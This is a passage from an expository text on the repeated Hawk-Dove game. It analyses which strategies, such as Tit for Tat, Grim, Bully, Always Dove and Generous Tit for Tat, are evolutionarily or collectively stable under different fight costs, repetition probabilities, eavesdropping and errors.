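This is 10.5% with C = 1 and 2.6% with C = 4. If the expression is above 1, which requires short contests and fights that do little damage, Suspicious Tit for Tat takes over. The population's average payoff falls only slightly, from 10 to 9.94 with C = 1.

Alternating players settle at a larger share, V(1 − w)/C, which is 20% when C = 1 and 5% when C = 4. Two of them fight in the first round, share in the second, and continue alternating, so they do each other only about half as much harm.

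A few Suspicious Tit for Tat players can help Tit for Tat by putting Always Dove at a disadvantage. Against one of them, Always Dove yields in the first round and shares from then on, for an expected payoff of 9, while Tit for Tat takes turns and gets 9.47. If the only strategies are Always Hawk, Always Dove, Tit for Tat and Suspicious Tit for Tat, selection therefore removes Always Dove, whose numbers would otherwise change only by chance. Alternating players can still invade, because they do far better against Suspicious Tit for Tat than Suspicious Tit for Tat does against itself.

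### Stability against every possible rival

A collectively stable strategy has to withstand every possible rival, but to test this we only need to find the best way of playing against the residents. Lipman analyzed a game that covers both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, so we can write the conditions in terms of the payoffs T, R, P and S and then substitute the Hawk-Dove values.

Always Hawk fights whatever its opponent does, so a newcomer's moves don't change how it plays in later rounds. In each round the newcomer gets P by fighting or S by yielding. If P is at least as large as S, no rival can do better than fight every time, so Always Hawk is collectively stable. In Hawk-Dove, this holds if C is no greater than V, whatever the value of w. If S is larger than P, the newcomer does best by yielding every time.

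**Tit for Tat** responds only to its opponent's last move. At any point, then, a newcomer faces one of two situations: the resident is about to play Dove, or it is about to play Hawk. Each time a situation recurs, the prospects are the same as before, so a move that was best the first time is still best. That leaves three ways of playing worth comparing:

- never fight, and earn what the residents earn;
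- fight in every round;
- fight when the resident is about to play Dove, and yield when it is about to play Hawk.

The third way produces the alternation in the table above. Tit for Tat is collectively stable if neither constant fighting nor alternation pays more than peace, which requires w to be at least as large as both

(T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

The expression on the right is below 1 only if 2R is greater than T + S. Lipman's condition for Tit for Tat includes this requirement. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two expressions equal 1/2 and 2/3, so Tit for Tat is collectively stable when w is 2/3 or more. In Hawk-Dove, 2R and T + S both equal V, so the expression on the right is exactly 1, no w below 1 is enough, and Tit for Tat is never collectively stable.

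A small change in the value of sharing can change whether Tit for Tat is stable. Suppose a carcass would partly spoil if one animal took it all, so two Doves get 1.2 each from a resource that is worth 2 to a single Hawk. The expression on the right falls to 0.8/1.2, so Tit for Tat is collectively stable in both examples if w is at least 2/3. If the two Doves waste time threatening each other and get only 0.8 each, alternation beats sharing even when the contest is certain to continue. As Lipman points out, cooperation in Chicken may not be the best outcome for the group.

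**Grim** plays Dove until its opponent first plays Hawk, and then plays Hawk for ever. A newcomer can no longer take turns, because Grim never returns to Dove. After its first attack, the newcomer's best course is to keep fighting if fights are cheap and to yield in every remaining round if they are costly. If attacking pays at all, it pays best in the first round, before the contest has had a chance to end. Grim is therefore collectively stable if w is at least

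(T − R)/(T − P) when P is greater than S, and
(T − R)/(T − S) when S is greater than P.

In Hawk-Dove, the threshold for w is V/(V + C) when C is less than V and 1/2 when C is greater. With V = 2 and C = 1, Grim needs a w of 2/3, the same as against Always Hawk alone. With C = 4, a w of 1/3 keeps out Always Hawk, but Grim needs 1/2 to keep out a rival that attacks once and then yields for good. At w = 0.4, Grim players earn 1.67 from each other, while an Always Hawk newcomer earns 1.33 and the rival that attacks once earns 2.

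Grim is stable but still open to drift, because Always Dove ties with Grim just as it ties with Tit for Tat. Grim and Tit for Tat also respond to Always Hawk in the same way, so the critical shares of 37% and 74% are the same for Grim.

### A Bully that yields to resistance

Geritz also sets Tit for Tat against a strategy called Bully, which opens with Hawk and then does the opposite of what its opponent did last. It keeps attacking opponents that yield and backs down from opponents that fight. Against Tit for Tat this produces a cycle of four rounds:

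| Round | Bully | Tit for Tat | Bully's gain or loss compared with a resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | D | gains V/2 |
| 2 | H | H | loses C/2 |
| 3 | D | H | loses V/2 |
| 4 | D | D | no difference |

The second round happens with probability w and the third with probability w². Over the cycle, Bully therefore comes out behind if V/2 is less than wC/2 + w²V/2. Rearranging gives Geritz's condition for Tit for Tat to resist Bully:

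V < wC/(1 − w²).

Our two examples satisfy this easily. Bully earns 9.24 from a Tit for Tat player when C = 1 and 5.32 when C = 4, compared with 10 for the residents. But keeping Bully out takes more repetition than keeping Always Hawk out. The required w rises from 0.67 to 0.78 when C = 1, and from 0.33 to 0.41 when C = 4.

A population of Bully players resists Tit for Tat only if V is greater than C(1 − w + w²)/(1 − w²). This threshold is always higher than the value of V at which Tit for Tat stops resisting Bully, so there is a narrow range of V in which each can invade the other and the two coexist. There is no range in which the starting shares determine the winner. Bully gives way to Always Hawk in every round after the first, and Geritz shows that it is never an ESS when the other strategies are Always Hawk and Always Dove.

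Bully is more dangerous than Always Hawk once some Always Dove players have drifted into a Tit for Tat population. It takes the whole resource from an Always Dove player in every round, just as Always Hawk does, but it loses less against Tit for Tat. With C = 1, Bully can invade once Always Dove makes up 7% of the peaceful population, compared with 26% for Always Hawk. With C = 4, the thresholds are 32% and 63%.

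### Four strategies at once

Ramazi and Cao study populations that start with any mixture of Always Dove, Tit for Tat, Suspicious Tit for Tat and Always Hawk, whereas the newcomers discussed so far entered populations close to equilibrium. They prove that, when fights are costly and each contest lasts exactly m rounds, the strategies' shares always settle down rather than cycling forever or fluctuating chaotically.

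Their method is to track two ratios. One is the number of Always Dove players for each Tit for Tat player, and the other is the number of Always Hawk players for each Suspicious Tit for Tat player. Whether one ratio rises or falls depends only on the level of the other. Suppose that V = 2, C = 4 and contests last ten rounds:

- Always Dove gains on Tit for Tat if there is more than one Always Hawk player for every nine Suspicious Tit for Tat players. Always Dove avoids the costly fights with Always Hawk, while Tit for Tat gets more from Suspicious Tit for Tat.
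- Always Hawk gains on Suspicious Tit for Tat if there are more than 17 Always Dove players for every nine Tit for Tat players. Always Hawk exploits Always Dove in every round, but fights Tit for Tat in nine rounds out of ten.

If both ratios start above these levels, each pushes the other higher until both kinds of copier die out and the population settles at half Always Hawk and half Always Dove. If both start below them, Tit for Tat takes over. From most other starting points, the population soon moves into one of these two regions. Each animal earns 10 per contest if Tit for Tat takes over, and 5 in the mixture of Always Hawk and Always Dove.

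The standard Hawk-Dove game, with 2R equal to T + S, is a borderline case in Ramazi and Cao's analysis, and the result depends on whether the number of rounds, m, is odd or even. When Suspicious Tit for Tat meets Tit for Tat, they take turns playing Hawk. In an even number of rounds, both get the same number of turns, so Suspicious Tit for Tat gains nothing by going first and dies out. In an odd number, Suspicious Tit for Tat gets one more turn and can survive at a share of V/(mC), which is 5.6% in contests of nine rounds. Tit for Tat makes up the rest, or shares it with Always Dove, as long as there is enough Tit for Tat to keep Always Hawk out. An uncertain ending works more like an odd number of rounds, because the player that goes first is ahead on average.

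If contests have an odd number of rounds, slightly raising the payoff to two Doves can eliminate Tit for Tat. Suppose a contest has three rounds, and two Doves each get more than half the resource but no more than two thirds. Suspicious Tit for Tat can still exploit Tit for Tat, because it takes the whole resource in two of the three rounds. Always Dove now does better than Tit for Tat against both Suspicious Tit for Tat and Always Hawk. Every population that starts with all four strategies ends up as a mixture of Always Hawk and Always Dove. The share of Always Hawk is below V/C, because two Doves get more than in the standard game. With V = 2 and C = 4, it is 40% if two Doves each get two thirds, compared with 50% if they each get half.

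Ramazi and Cao stress that when fights are costly, Always Dove can survive from some starting points whatever the payoffs, and they call it perhaps the most robust of the four strategies. Its survival is guaranteed because the mixture of Always Hawk and Always Dove is an ESS whenever fights are costly, but Always Hawk survives in that mixture too. Always Dove is more robust than Always Hawk only because it can also persist alongside Tit for Tat in peaceful populations.

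### Why no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable

Always Dove ties with Tit for Tat, and in general every pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses its moves at random, has rivals that tie with it. García and van Veelen credit Selten and Hammerstein (1984) with showing that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no ESS. The argument from ties does not depend on how the payoffs rank, so it also applies to Hawk-Dove, whatever the cost of a fight.

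Boyd and Lorberbaum showed that a strategy that ties with the residents can drive them out if some third strategy is present in small numbers. Brembs explains this with Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two Hawk moves in a row. It ties with Tit for Tat in a peaceful population. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, it does better than Tit for Tat against Suspicious Tit for Tat, because it ignores that strategy's opening attack and both players then cooperate. If mutation keeps supplying a few Suspicious Tit for Tat players, Tit for Two Tats spreads without relying on chance.

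This example fails in Hawk-Dove, because forgiving the first attack helps only if sharing is better than taking turns, and here it is not. Against Suspicious Tit for Tat, Tit for Two Tats yields once and then shares, for an expected score of 9, while Tit for Tat takes turns attacking and gets 9.47.

Other trios do the same job, and which one works depends on the cost:

- **When fights are costly**, a few Always Hawk players are enough. Always Dove ties with Tit for Tat in a peaceful population and does better against Always Hawk, so it spreads.
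- **When fights are cheap**, a few alternating players give the advantage to Grim. Tit for Tat yields in every round in which an alternating player attacks. Grim yields only to the first attack and fights back from then on, and it still takes the whole resource whenever its opponent plays Dove. With C = 1, Grim earns 11.6 from an alternating player and Tit for Tat earns 9.47.

García and van Veelen point out that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies, meaning strategies that do at least as well as any rare newcomer. (In Hawk-Dove, Grim is neutrally stable when w is above its threshold, but Tit for Tat is not.) However, every neutrally stable strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is open to indirect invasion, in which a strategy that ties with the residents spreads by chance and lets in another that could not have invaded alone.

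Always Hawk is vulnerable in the same way, even when fights do little damage. Suspicious Tit for Tat can drift into an Always Hawk population because everyone still fights in every round. In García and van Veelen's example, a strategy that plays Dove twice before it starts copying can then invade by getting the Suspicious Tit for Tat players to play Dove. In Hawk-Dove, ordinary Tit for Tat can also invade this way. With C = 1, a lone Tit for Tat player earns 9.47 against a Suspicious Tit for Tat player and 4.5 against an Always Hawk player, while the residents earn 5, so it invades once Suspicious Tit for Tat makes up about 10% of the population.

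If every population that looks stable can eventually be replaced, a long simulation should keep moving between peace and fighting. García and van Veelen tested this with simulations in which each strategy was a machine with internal states, and mutations could add, remove or rewire states without limit. Players met at random, and those that earned more left more offspring. With 512 players and one mutation in every 10,000 births, the population went back and forth between cooperation and defection. They conclude that more sophisticated strategies cannot end these cycles, and that the amount of cooperation depends more on which kinds of mutation arise than on how sophisticated the strategies are.

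These simulations used the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they are most relevant to Hawk-Dove when fights cause little harm. When fights cause serious harm, a population of only Always Hawk is not even collectively stable, and the usual alternative to a peaceful population is a mixture of Always Hawk and Always Dove. That mixture is an ESS against the four strategies in Ramazi and Cao's model, but other strategies could do as well as its members and enter by drift.

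Several authors have argued that the absence of an ESS matters less than it seems, partly because real players make mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that if mistakes are always possible, a pure strategy can be an ESS provided that it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes make every situation come up occasionally, so strategies that would otherwise tie earn different amounts. Always Hawk meets this requirement in Hawk-Dove when the resource is worth more than the harm from losing a fight, because fighting is then the best reply to Always Hawk whatever has happened before. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* similarly suggests that the absence of an ESS may be a technicality that depends on players being too perfect.

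Another reply is to look for stable populations instead of stable strategies. Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity*, look for them in all symmetric two-player, two-move games, including Hawk-Dove. They let players respond to both players' last moves, and trace how one stable population replaces another after an invasion. This approach is useful for cases like the mixture of Tit for Tat and Suspicious Tit for Tat, which resists both Always Hawk and Always Dove even though neither strategy is stable alone in the examples.

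Mutation can also protect cooperation. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) finds that in its model, mutations help populations reach cooperative equilibria and make those equilibria more robust against neutral invasions. In Hawk-Dove, the effect depends on which mutants appear and on the cost of fighting. When that cost is low, rare Always Hawk and Suspicious Tit for Tat players both give Tit for Tat an advantage over Always Dove. When it is high, Suspicious Tit for Tat players still favor Tit for Tat, but Always Hawk players favor Always Dove and have a much stronger effect. With C = 4, it takes 19 Suspicious Tit for Tat players to cancel the effect of one Always Hawk player.

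## Whether retaliating against a committed Hawk is worth its cost

When fights are costly, Always Dove does better than Tit for Tat wherever a few Always Hawk players are around, because it never pays for a fight. Yet Tit for Tat's readiness to fight is what keeps Always Hawk out. The usual defence of retaliation is that it deters attackers, and the argument rests on three premises:

- an attacker loses more in later fights than it gains from its first, unopposed attack;
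- the victim really does fight back;
- the attacker can respond by stopping.

The examples keep V = 2 and w = 0.9, with C = 1 for cheap fights and C = 4 for costly ones.

### Testing the deterrence argument

Attackers lose more in the long run as fights get more harmful. Compared with sharing, Always Hawk gains 1 from its first attack on a Tit for Tat player, then loses a total of 4.5 over the later rounds if C is 1, or 18 if C is 4.

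A higher C makes retaliation a stronger deterrent, but it also makes it less plausible that the victim will fight back, because fighting harms the victim as much as its opponent. With C = 1, fighting back gains the victim 0.5 a round on average, so it should do so even if it can't change its opponent's behaviour. With C = 4, each fight loses the victim 1 on average, while yielding would lose it nothing.

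Yielding can also be pointless when it would not preserve any chance of reproducing later. Leimar and McNamara give the example of newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Each queen therefore has very little to lose by fighting compared with what she could win.

Whether an attacker can stop matters most when fights are costly. Suppose it gives up after one fight: it attacks in the first two rounds, yields in the third while Tit for Tat plays Hawk, and shares from then on. With C = 4, Tit for Tat's expected payoff is 8, compared with 0 for yielding to every attack. Against Always Hawk, which never stops, Tit for Tat's expected payoff is −9. A victim that can't tell the two kinds of attacker apart should prefer Tit for Tat to constant yielding only if more than 53% of attackers are the kind that stops.

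The victim could fight back once and then play Dove for good, whatever the attacker does. This limits its loss against Always Hawk to 0.9, and it beats constant yielding if just 11% of attackers stop after one fight. But Always Hawk can invade a population of such players, because it earns 17.3 from each of them, while they earn 10 from each other. To keep Always Hawk out, they would have to fight for at least five rounds before giving up.

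An Always Hawk player by definition never learns from retaliation, but retaliation can reduce the number of offspring it leaves, so fewer Always Hawk players appear in the next generation. This benefits every peaceful animal, including Always Dove players, which never fight, but only the retaliators lose fitness by fighting back.

### Which strategy breaks up a population of Hawks

When fights are costly, both Tit for Tat and Always Dove can invade Always Hawk, which agrees with Lipman's finding that constant aggression is unstable in Chicken. In the payoff table in Geritz's model solutions, a lone Always Dove player gets 0 per contest and a lone Tit for Tat player gets −9, while the Always Hawk residents get −10. Under the replicator dynamics, while nearly everyone still plays Always Hawk, Always Dove therefore multiplies about a thousandfold in the time Tit for Tat takes to double.

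So Always Dove can invade a population of Always Hawk but cannot take it over. It spreads until the two strategies are equally common, and a lone Tit for Tat player cannot invade that mixture.

Tit for Tat can take over if it starts with a larger share of the population, but only if Always Dove is rare. Suppose Tit for Tat begins at 10% and nearly everyone else plays Always Hawk. The exact solution of the replicator equations for these three strategies shows that Tit for Tat takes over only if there is less than about one Always Dove player for every 70 Tit for Tat players. If Tit for Tat begins at 1%, even one Always Dove player for every 50 million Tit for Tat players is too many.

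Invading later is no easier for Tit for Tat. Once the population has settled at an even mixture of Always Hawk and Always Dove, Tit for Tat must jump to about 43% of the population to take over. A small cluster can also grow if its members have at least 47% of their contests with each other. When fights did little damage, a cluster needed only 9.1% to invade Always Hawk. The strategy that best resists Hawks is therefore unlikely to replace them unless something else first removes the Always Dove players or brings the retaliators together.

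When fights do little harm, neither a lone Tit for Tat player nor a lone Always Dove player can invade a population of Always Hawk, but Tit for Tat comes much closer. It scores only 0.5 less than the residents, while Always Dove scores 5 less, because fighting a Hawk now scores more than yielding to it.

### Would a reasoning player carry out the threat?

Game theorists ask whether a player who makes a threat would still want to carry it out when the time came. A pair of strategies is *subgame perfect* if, from every point the game could reach, neither player could do better by departing from its strategy while the other sticks to its own. This must hold even at points the players would reach only if one of them had departed from its strategy. A pair that relies on a threat the player would do better not to carry out is therefore not subgame perfect.

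Rasmusen (2009), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, says that Tit for Tat is "almost never perfect" in the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If one Tit for Tat player defects once and then goes back to copying, and the other retaliates, the two take turns defecting forever. In Rasmusen's example, mutual cooperation pays each player 5 a round, while a lone defector gets 10 and the victim gets −5. Taking turns averages 2.5 a round, so the victim would do better to ignore the first defection.

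This argument doesn't carry over to Hawk-Dove, where taking turns averages as much as sharing. The victim of a single attack even gains by retaliating, because it then takes the whole resource in the next round. It expects 10.53 if it retaliates and 10 if it ignores the attack. Tit for Tat fails for two other reasons. A player gains by making the first attack, as the alternating players showed. And if two Tit for Tat players both play Hawk in the same round, they will keep fighting until the contest ends, for −10 each with C = 4. If one of them yielded once, the two would start taking turns, and the one that yielded would expect 9.47. Even with C = 1, yielding once would raise its payoff from 5 to 9.47.

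Grim does better when fights do little harm, because fighting is then the best reply to an opponent certain to fight. This makes the threat credible in Rasmusen's version, where both players switch to permanent aggression as soon as either attacks. With C = 4, both players would rather yield than carry out the threat.

When fights are costly, a different threat is credible. Suppose two players share until one of them attacks alone, after which the attacker must play Dove and the victim Hawk for the rest of the contest. (If both attack at once, they carry on sharing.) Neither gains by leaving these roles, because the attacker gets 0 as Dove and would get less by fighting, while the victim already gets the whole resource. An attack brings 2 at once and nothing afterwards, whereas continued sharing would have brought 10 in total. This threat prevents attacks whenever w is at least 1/2, however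 large C is.

It works only if the attacker accepts the punishment, and Always Hawk doesn't. A victim that kept retaliating would fight every round after the first and score −9, the same as Tit for Tat. If the victim knew it was facing Always Hawk, it would do best to yield. Being unable to back down is therefore an advantage in Chicken if the opponent is able to back down.

### Inherited threats

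*The rarer-sex effect* describes evolutionary game theory as replacing the assumption that players are rational with Darwinian selection. An animal that has inherited Tit for Tat doesn't work out whether fighting is worthwhile before it retaliates, and neither does a computer program written to copy its opponent. Both retaliate even when it harms them, so the attacker suffers losses whether or not the threat would be credible from a rational player.

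Rasmusen uses a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length to show how useful a binding commitment can be. One player must first commit to a strategy for the whole game, and the other then chooses its own strategy knowing the first player's. In one possible equilibrium, the first player commits to Grim and the second cooperates until the last round, when it defects. Without commitment, both would defect from the start.

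This reply answers the objection within a single contest. Across generations, however, selection acts against the threat if animals that carry it out at a loss leave fewer offspring. A few Always Hawk players in the population therefore give Always Dove an advantage over Tit for Tat when fights do serious harm, and give Tit for Tat the advantage when the harm is slight. The argument from inheritance is thus most convincing when fights do little harm, which is also when a reasoning animal would be willing to fight.

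### When one player always yields

Repeated contests can have outcomes other than sharing or endless fighting. Houston and McNamara (1991), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies in the repeated hawk-dove game*, examined which strategies are stable under repetition. Hall and colleagues place their work among models in which winners and losers end up dividing the resource unequally, most of them based on the Hawk-Dove framework that Maynard Smith described in 1979.

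When losing a fight does more harm than the resource is worth, a player does best to play Dove against Hawk and Hawk against Dove. One player can therefore end up always yielding, since neither gains by changing alone once the pair has fallen into these roles. If losing does less harm than the resource is worth, the yielding player does better to fight back, so the roles don't last.

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, saw people move towards such roles in the laboratory. Players earned payoffs continuously during each 120-second period. When the experimenters matched everyone within a single population, play came close to the mixture that the one-round theory predicts. When they split the same people into two populations and matched across them, play moved clearly towards the unequal outcome, in which one side fights and the other yields. This setting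 differs from a contest between two animals that remember each other, but the result supports the idea that players need some way to tell their roles apart.

Evenly matched animals could use the result of their first fight to settle later contests. Under this rule, called First Fight here, an animal plays Hawk from the start but switches to Dove for good if it loses the first fight. Two First Fight players fight once, and the winner takes the whole resource in that round and every later one. With C = 4, each expects a total payoff of 8 at the outset, only 2 less than if they had shared throughout.

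Another cue is the order of arrival. Under the *Bourgeois* strategy, which Rasmusen describes for the one-round game, an animal plays Hawk if it arrives first and Dove if it arrives second, so two Bourgeois players never fight. The table compares these rules when C = 4, assuming that each animal is equally likely to arrive first in every round. It also includes Quitter, which plays Hawk until it loses a fight in any round and then plays Dove for good.

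| Strategy | Earns from Always Hawk | Always Hawk earns from it | Earns from its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | −9 | −7 | 10 |
| First Fight | −5.5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Bourgeois | −5 | 5 | 10 |
| Quitter | −1.8 | 14.5 | 8 |
| Always Dove | 0 | 20 | 10 |

All five strategies can invade Always Hawk, because Always Hawk players earn −10 against each other. The less a strategy loses to Always Hawk, the more Always Hawk gains from it. Quitter and Always Dove give way so readily that Always Hawk can invade them. It can't invade the other three, though First Fight and Bourgeois lose little more than half as much to it as Tit for Tat does. Unlike Quitter, a First Fight player that wins the first fight keeps defending its position even if it loses later fights.

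First Fight can also invade the even mixture of Always Hawk and Always Dove that Tit for Tat cannot. It earns 7.25 there, against the residents' 5, because it fights some of the Always Hawk players only once and takes the whole resource from every Always Dove player. The drawback is inequality, since the first fight alone decides which of two equally strong animals gets everything afterwards.

### When bystanders watch the fights

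In the models so far, an animal learns only from its own encounters. In 2001 the biologist Rufus Johnstone extended the Hawk-Dove game to animals that watch others fight, as Siamese fighting fish do. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) restates his model before adding relatedness to it. Animals in the model meet many opponents at random, whereas a Tit for Tat player meets a known rival repeatedly. Besides Always Hawk and Always Dove, the model includes an eavesdropper, which plays Dove against an opponent that won its last encounter and Hawk against one that lost. When two animals both play Dove, one of them gets the whole resource by chance, so every encounter has a winner.

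When fights are costly, eavesdroppers, Always Hawk and Always Dove coexist. If V = 2 and C = 4, the equilibrium formula in Baker and colleagues gives 40% eavesdroppers, 50% Always Hawk and 10% Always Dove. The frequency of fights can then be calculated from how often each type has just won. The second column of figures is for double the cost.

| | V = 2, C = 4 | V = 2, C = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdroppers | 40% | 50% |
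| Always Hawk | 50% | 25% |
| Always Dove | 10% | 25% |
| Encounters that become fights | 44% | 17% |
| The same without eavesdroppers | 25% | 6% |

Eavesdropping leads to more fights overall, even though eavesdroppers avoid some fights with known winners. With C = 4, the share of encounters that become fights rises from 25% to 44%, and the average payoff per encounter drops from 0.5 to 0.125. Animals play Hawk 70% of the time, so 49% of encounters would become fights if they chose independently of their opponents.

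The reason is that a win now also makes later opponents more likely to yield. Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* quotes Johnstone as writing that a winner's reputation "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource". In the example with C = 4, an Always Hawk player has won its last encounter 69% of the time, and whenever it has, an eavesdropper gives way without a fight. Eavesdroppers therefore reward a record of aggression, which Tit for Tat punishes. It is sensible for each eavesdropper to yield to a likely fighter, but together they increase the payoff from fighting.

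Baker and colleagues found an exception when animals tend to meet their own type. Fighting can then be rarer with eavesdroppers than without them, but only in a narrow range of cases where losing costs little more than the resource is worth, eavesdroppers often mistake winners for losers, and relatedness is moderate. If relatedness is high enough, Always Dove takes over and all fighting stops.

Johnstone's result also depends on every animal being equally strong, so that a past win doesn't predict who would win the next fight. In Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt's model, strength varies. Bystanders can therefore learn about an animal's strength from its victories, and eavesdropping reduces the number of aggressive encounters.

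## What mistakes do to Tit for Tat

An animal following a rule may attack by mistake when it should hold back, or hold back when it should attack. Two Tit for Tat players copy each other's mistakes, so a single mistake can affect many later rounds. Suppose every intended move has the same small chance, ε, of turning into the other move. In this example, player A attacks by mistake in rounds 2 and 5 (in bold).

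| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | D | **H** | D | H | **H** | H | H |
| Player B | D | D | H | D | H | H | H |

After the first mistake, the two players take turns attacking. In round 5, player A mistakenly attacks instead of playing Dove, and from then on both fight. If player B had mistakenly played Dove instead of Hawk in that round, the pair would have returned to peace. The two mistakes are equally likely. Fighting also lasts until one player makes a mistake, and then the pair goes back to taking turns attacking.

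If ε is 1%, each of these phases lasts about 50 rounds on average. A phase of taking turns follows every phase of peace or fighting, so the pair spends half its time taking turns, a quarter at peace and a quarter fighting. All four combinations of moves are therefore equally common in a very long contest, and each player averages

[V/2 + V + 0 + (V − C)/2]/4 = V/2 − C/8

per round, instead of V/2. With V = 2, this is 0.875 when C is 1, 0.5 when C is 4 and 0 when C is 8. Once C exceeds 4V, the average is negative. Two players who toss a coin in every round would do equally well, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dilão and Graciano, in *Evaluating deterministic policies in two-player iterated games*, derive the same kind of average for players who choose at random.

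In Hawk-Dove, taking turns gives the same average payoff as sharing, so the whole loss comes from the fights. With Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average falls from 3 to 2.25, and part of that drop comes from taking turns.

Mistakes matter more in longer contests. *The Calculus of Selfishness* (Sigmund, 2010) shows that when both players respond only to each other's last move, their moves in each round are independent. Each player's chance of attacking in round n is [1 − (1 − 2ε)ⁿ]/2, which starts at ε and rises towards one half. The chance of a fight is the square of this. The table gives the results for ε = 1%, V = 2 and C = 4.

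| Average rounds in a contest | Rounds with a fight | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 13% | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 0.53 |
| no limit | 25% | 0.50 |

Rare mistakes have little effect on the players' payoffs in contests of ten rounds, but reduce them by about a quarter in contests of a hundred rounds.

The outcome is worse if animals sometimes attack by accident but never hold back by accident, because no mistake can then end the fighting. Sigmund analyzes the matching case in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players may fail to help but never help unintentionally. With ε at 1%, two Tit for Tat players start fighting after about 150 rounds on average and fight for the rest of the contest.

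### Who gains from the mistakes

Always Hawk does not gain enough from mistakes to invade. In very long contests with rare errors, the three strategies earn the following per round in a population of Tit for Tat:

| | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always Hawk | 0.5 | −1 | −3 |
| Always Dove | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Always Hawk earns 3C/8 less than the residents, compared with C/2 less without errors, so mistakes reduce its disadvantage without eliminating it. Always Dove, which would otherwise tie with the residents, now earns C/8 more because it avoids cycles of retaliation.

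Always Dove therefore spreads by selection rather than chance. Tit for Tat survives at a low share because it gains a little when an Always Dove player attacks by accident: it attacks in the next round and takes the whole resource. Tit for Tat's share settles at about 4εV/C. With ε at 1%, that is 8% when C is 1 and 2% when C is 4, both far below the share needed to keep Always Hawk out.

When C is 4, an invasion by Always Hawk then ends in an even mixture of Always Hawk and Always Dove, as it does without mistakes.

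When C is 1, the three strategies replace one another in a cycle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tit for Tat replaces unconditional defectors, unconditional cooperators replace Tit for Tat, and defectors replace the cooperators, a cycle Sigmund compares to rock-scissors-paper. In Hawk-Dove, the replicator equations have the same form as the standard predator-prey equations, with Always Hawk as the predator and Always Dove as the prey. In the limit of very long contests and very rare errors, the shares circle indefinitely around 62% Tit for Tat, 23% Always Dove and 15% Always Hawk. Sigmund finds that in contests of limited length, defectors still take over permanently if Tit for Tat starts below a certain share.

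In short contests, however, mistakes protect Tit for Tat against the drift towards Always Dove. The first accident between two Tit for Tat players doesn't lower their average payoff, because it only starts them taking turns to attack. An Always Dove player loses out whenever its opponent attacks by accident, because it never attacks back. With ε at 1%, Always Dove has the advantage in a Tit for Tat population only if the average contest length exceeds a threshold, which is about 13 rounds when C is 1 and between five and six when C is 4.

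Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, found an equally sharp effect of errors in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on networks. When players react only to the opponent's last move and never randomize, as in Tit for Tat, repetition greatly helps cooperation spread in endless games without errors, but doesn't help at all if there is any chance of error. If players also consider their own last move, repetition still helps when errors are rare.

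### Generous Tit for Tat

One repair is Generous Tit for Tat, which answers Dove with Dove and, with probability g, also answers Hawk with Dove. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) describes simulations in which a version with g = 1/3 evolved. With ε at 1%, two such players fight in fewer than one round in a thousand. Even a g of 10% reduces fights from 25% of rounds to 0.7%.

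Against Always Hawk, a generous player avoids a share g of the fights. With C = 4 and g = 1/3, it loses 0.67 a round instead of 1. Always Hawk averages 0, which is still well below the 1 that the residents earn from each other. In general, generosity keeps Always Hawk out of very long contests if

g < C/(V + C).

The limit is 1/3 when C is 1 and 2/3 when C is 4, so the population can safely forgive more when fights do more damage.

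Generous Tit for Tat has more trouble keeping out players that alternate Hawk and Dove. An alternating player gets the whole resource in the round when it plays Hawk, and it faces retaliation only some of the time in the next. It earns gV/4 a round more than the residents, or 0.17 when g is 1/3. This advantage shrinks toward zero against ordinary Tit for Tat as contests get longer, but not against Generous Tit for Tat.

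Sigmund also gives a general formula for how strategies of this kind evolve by small steps in endless games. Let r be how much more likely a player is to attack after a Hawk move than after a Dove move. With Hawk-Dove payoffs, slightly more aggressive players can invade as long as the share of Hawk moves in the population is below

(V/C) × (1 − r)/(1 + r).

If players ignore each other's moves, r is 0 and the formula gives V/C, the share of Hawk moves in the one-round game. That share falls to zero as r approaches 1, as in Tit for Tat. With generosity g = 1/3, r is about 2/3, and at C = 4 the share of Hawk moves can gradually rise to 10%. Generosity therefore stops the feuds but allows a few deliberate attacks.

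In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Generous Tit for Tat needs Tit for Tat to spread first. Sigmund describes simulations from 1992 that began with a random mix of strategies. A strategy close to constant defection took over first, then a near copy of Tit for Tat displaced it, and a generous version spread only after that. In Hawk-Dove with costly fights, a generous player can invade Always Hawk on its own, as Tit for Tat can.

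### Contrite Tit for Tat and Pavlov

Contrite Tit for Tat handles accidents by tracking who is to blame. Both players start in good standing. A player loses its good standing by attacking an opponent that is in good standing, and regains it by playing Dove. A player using this strategy plays Hawk only when it is in good standing and its opponent is not. After an accidental attack, the attacker accepts one round of retaliation, and then both players return to sharing.

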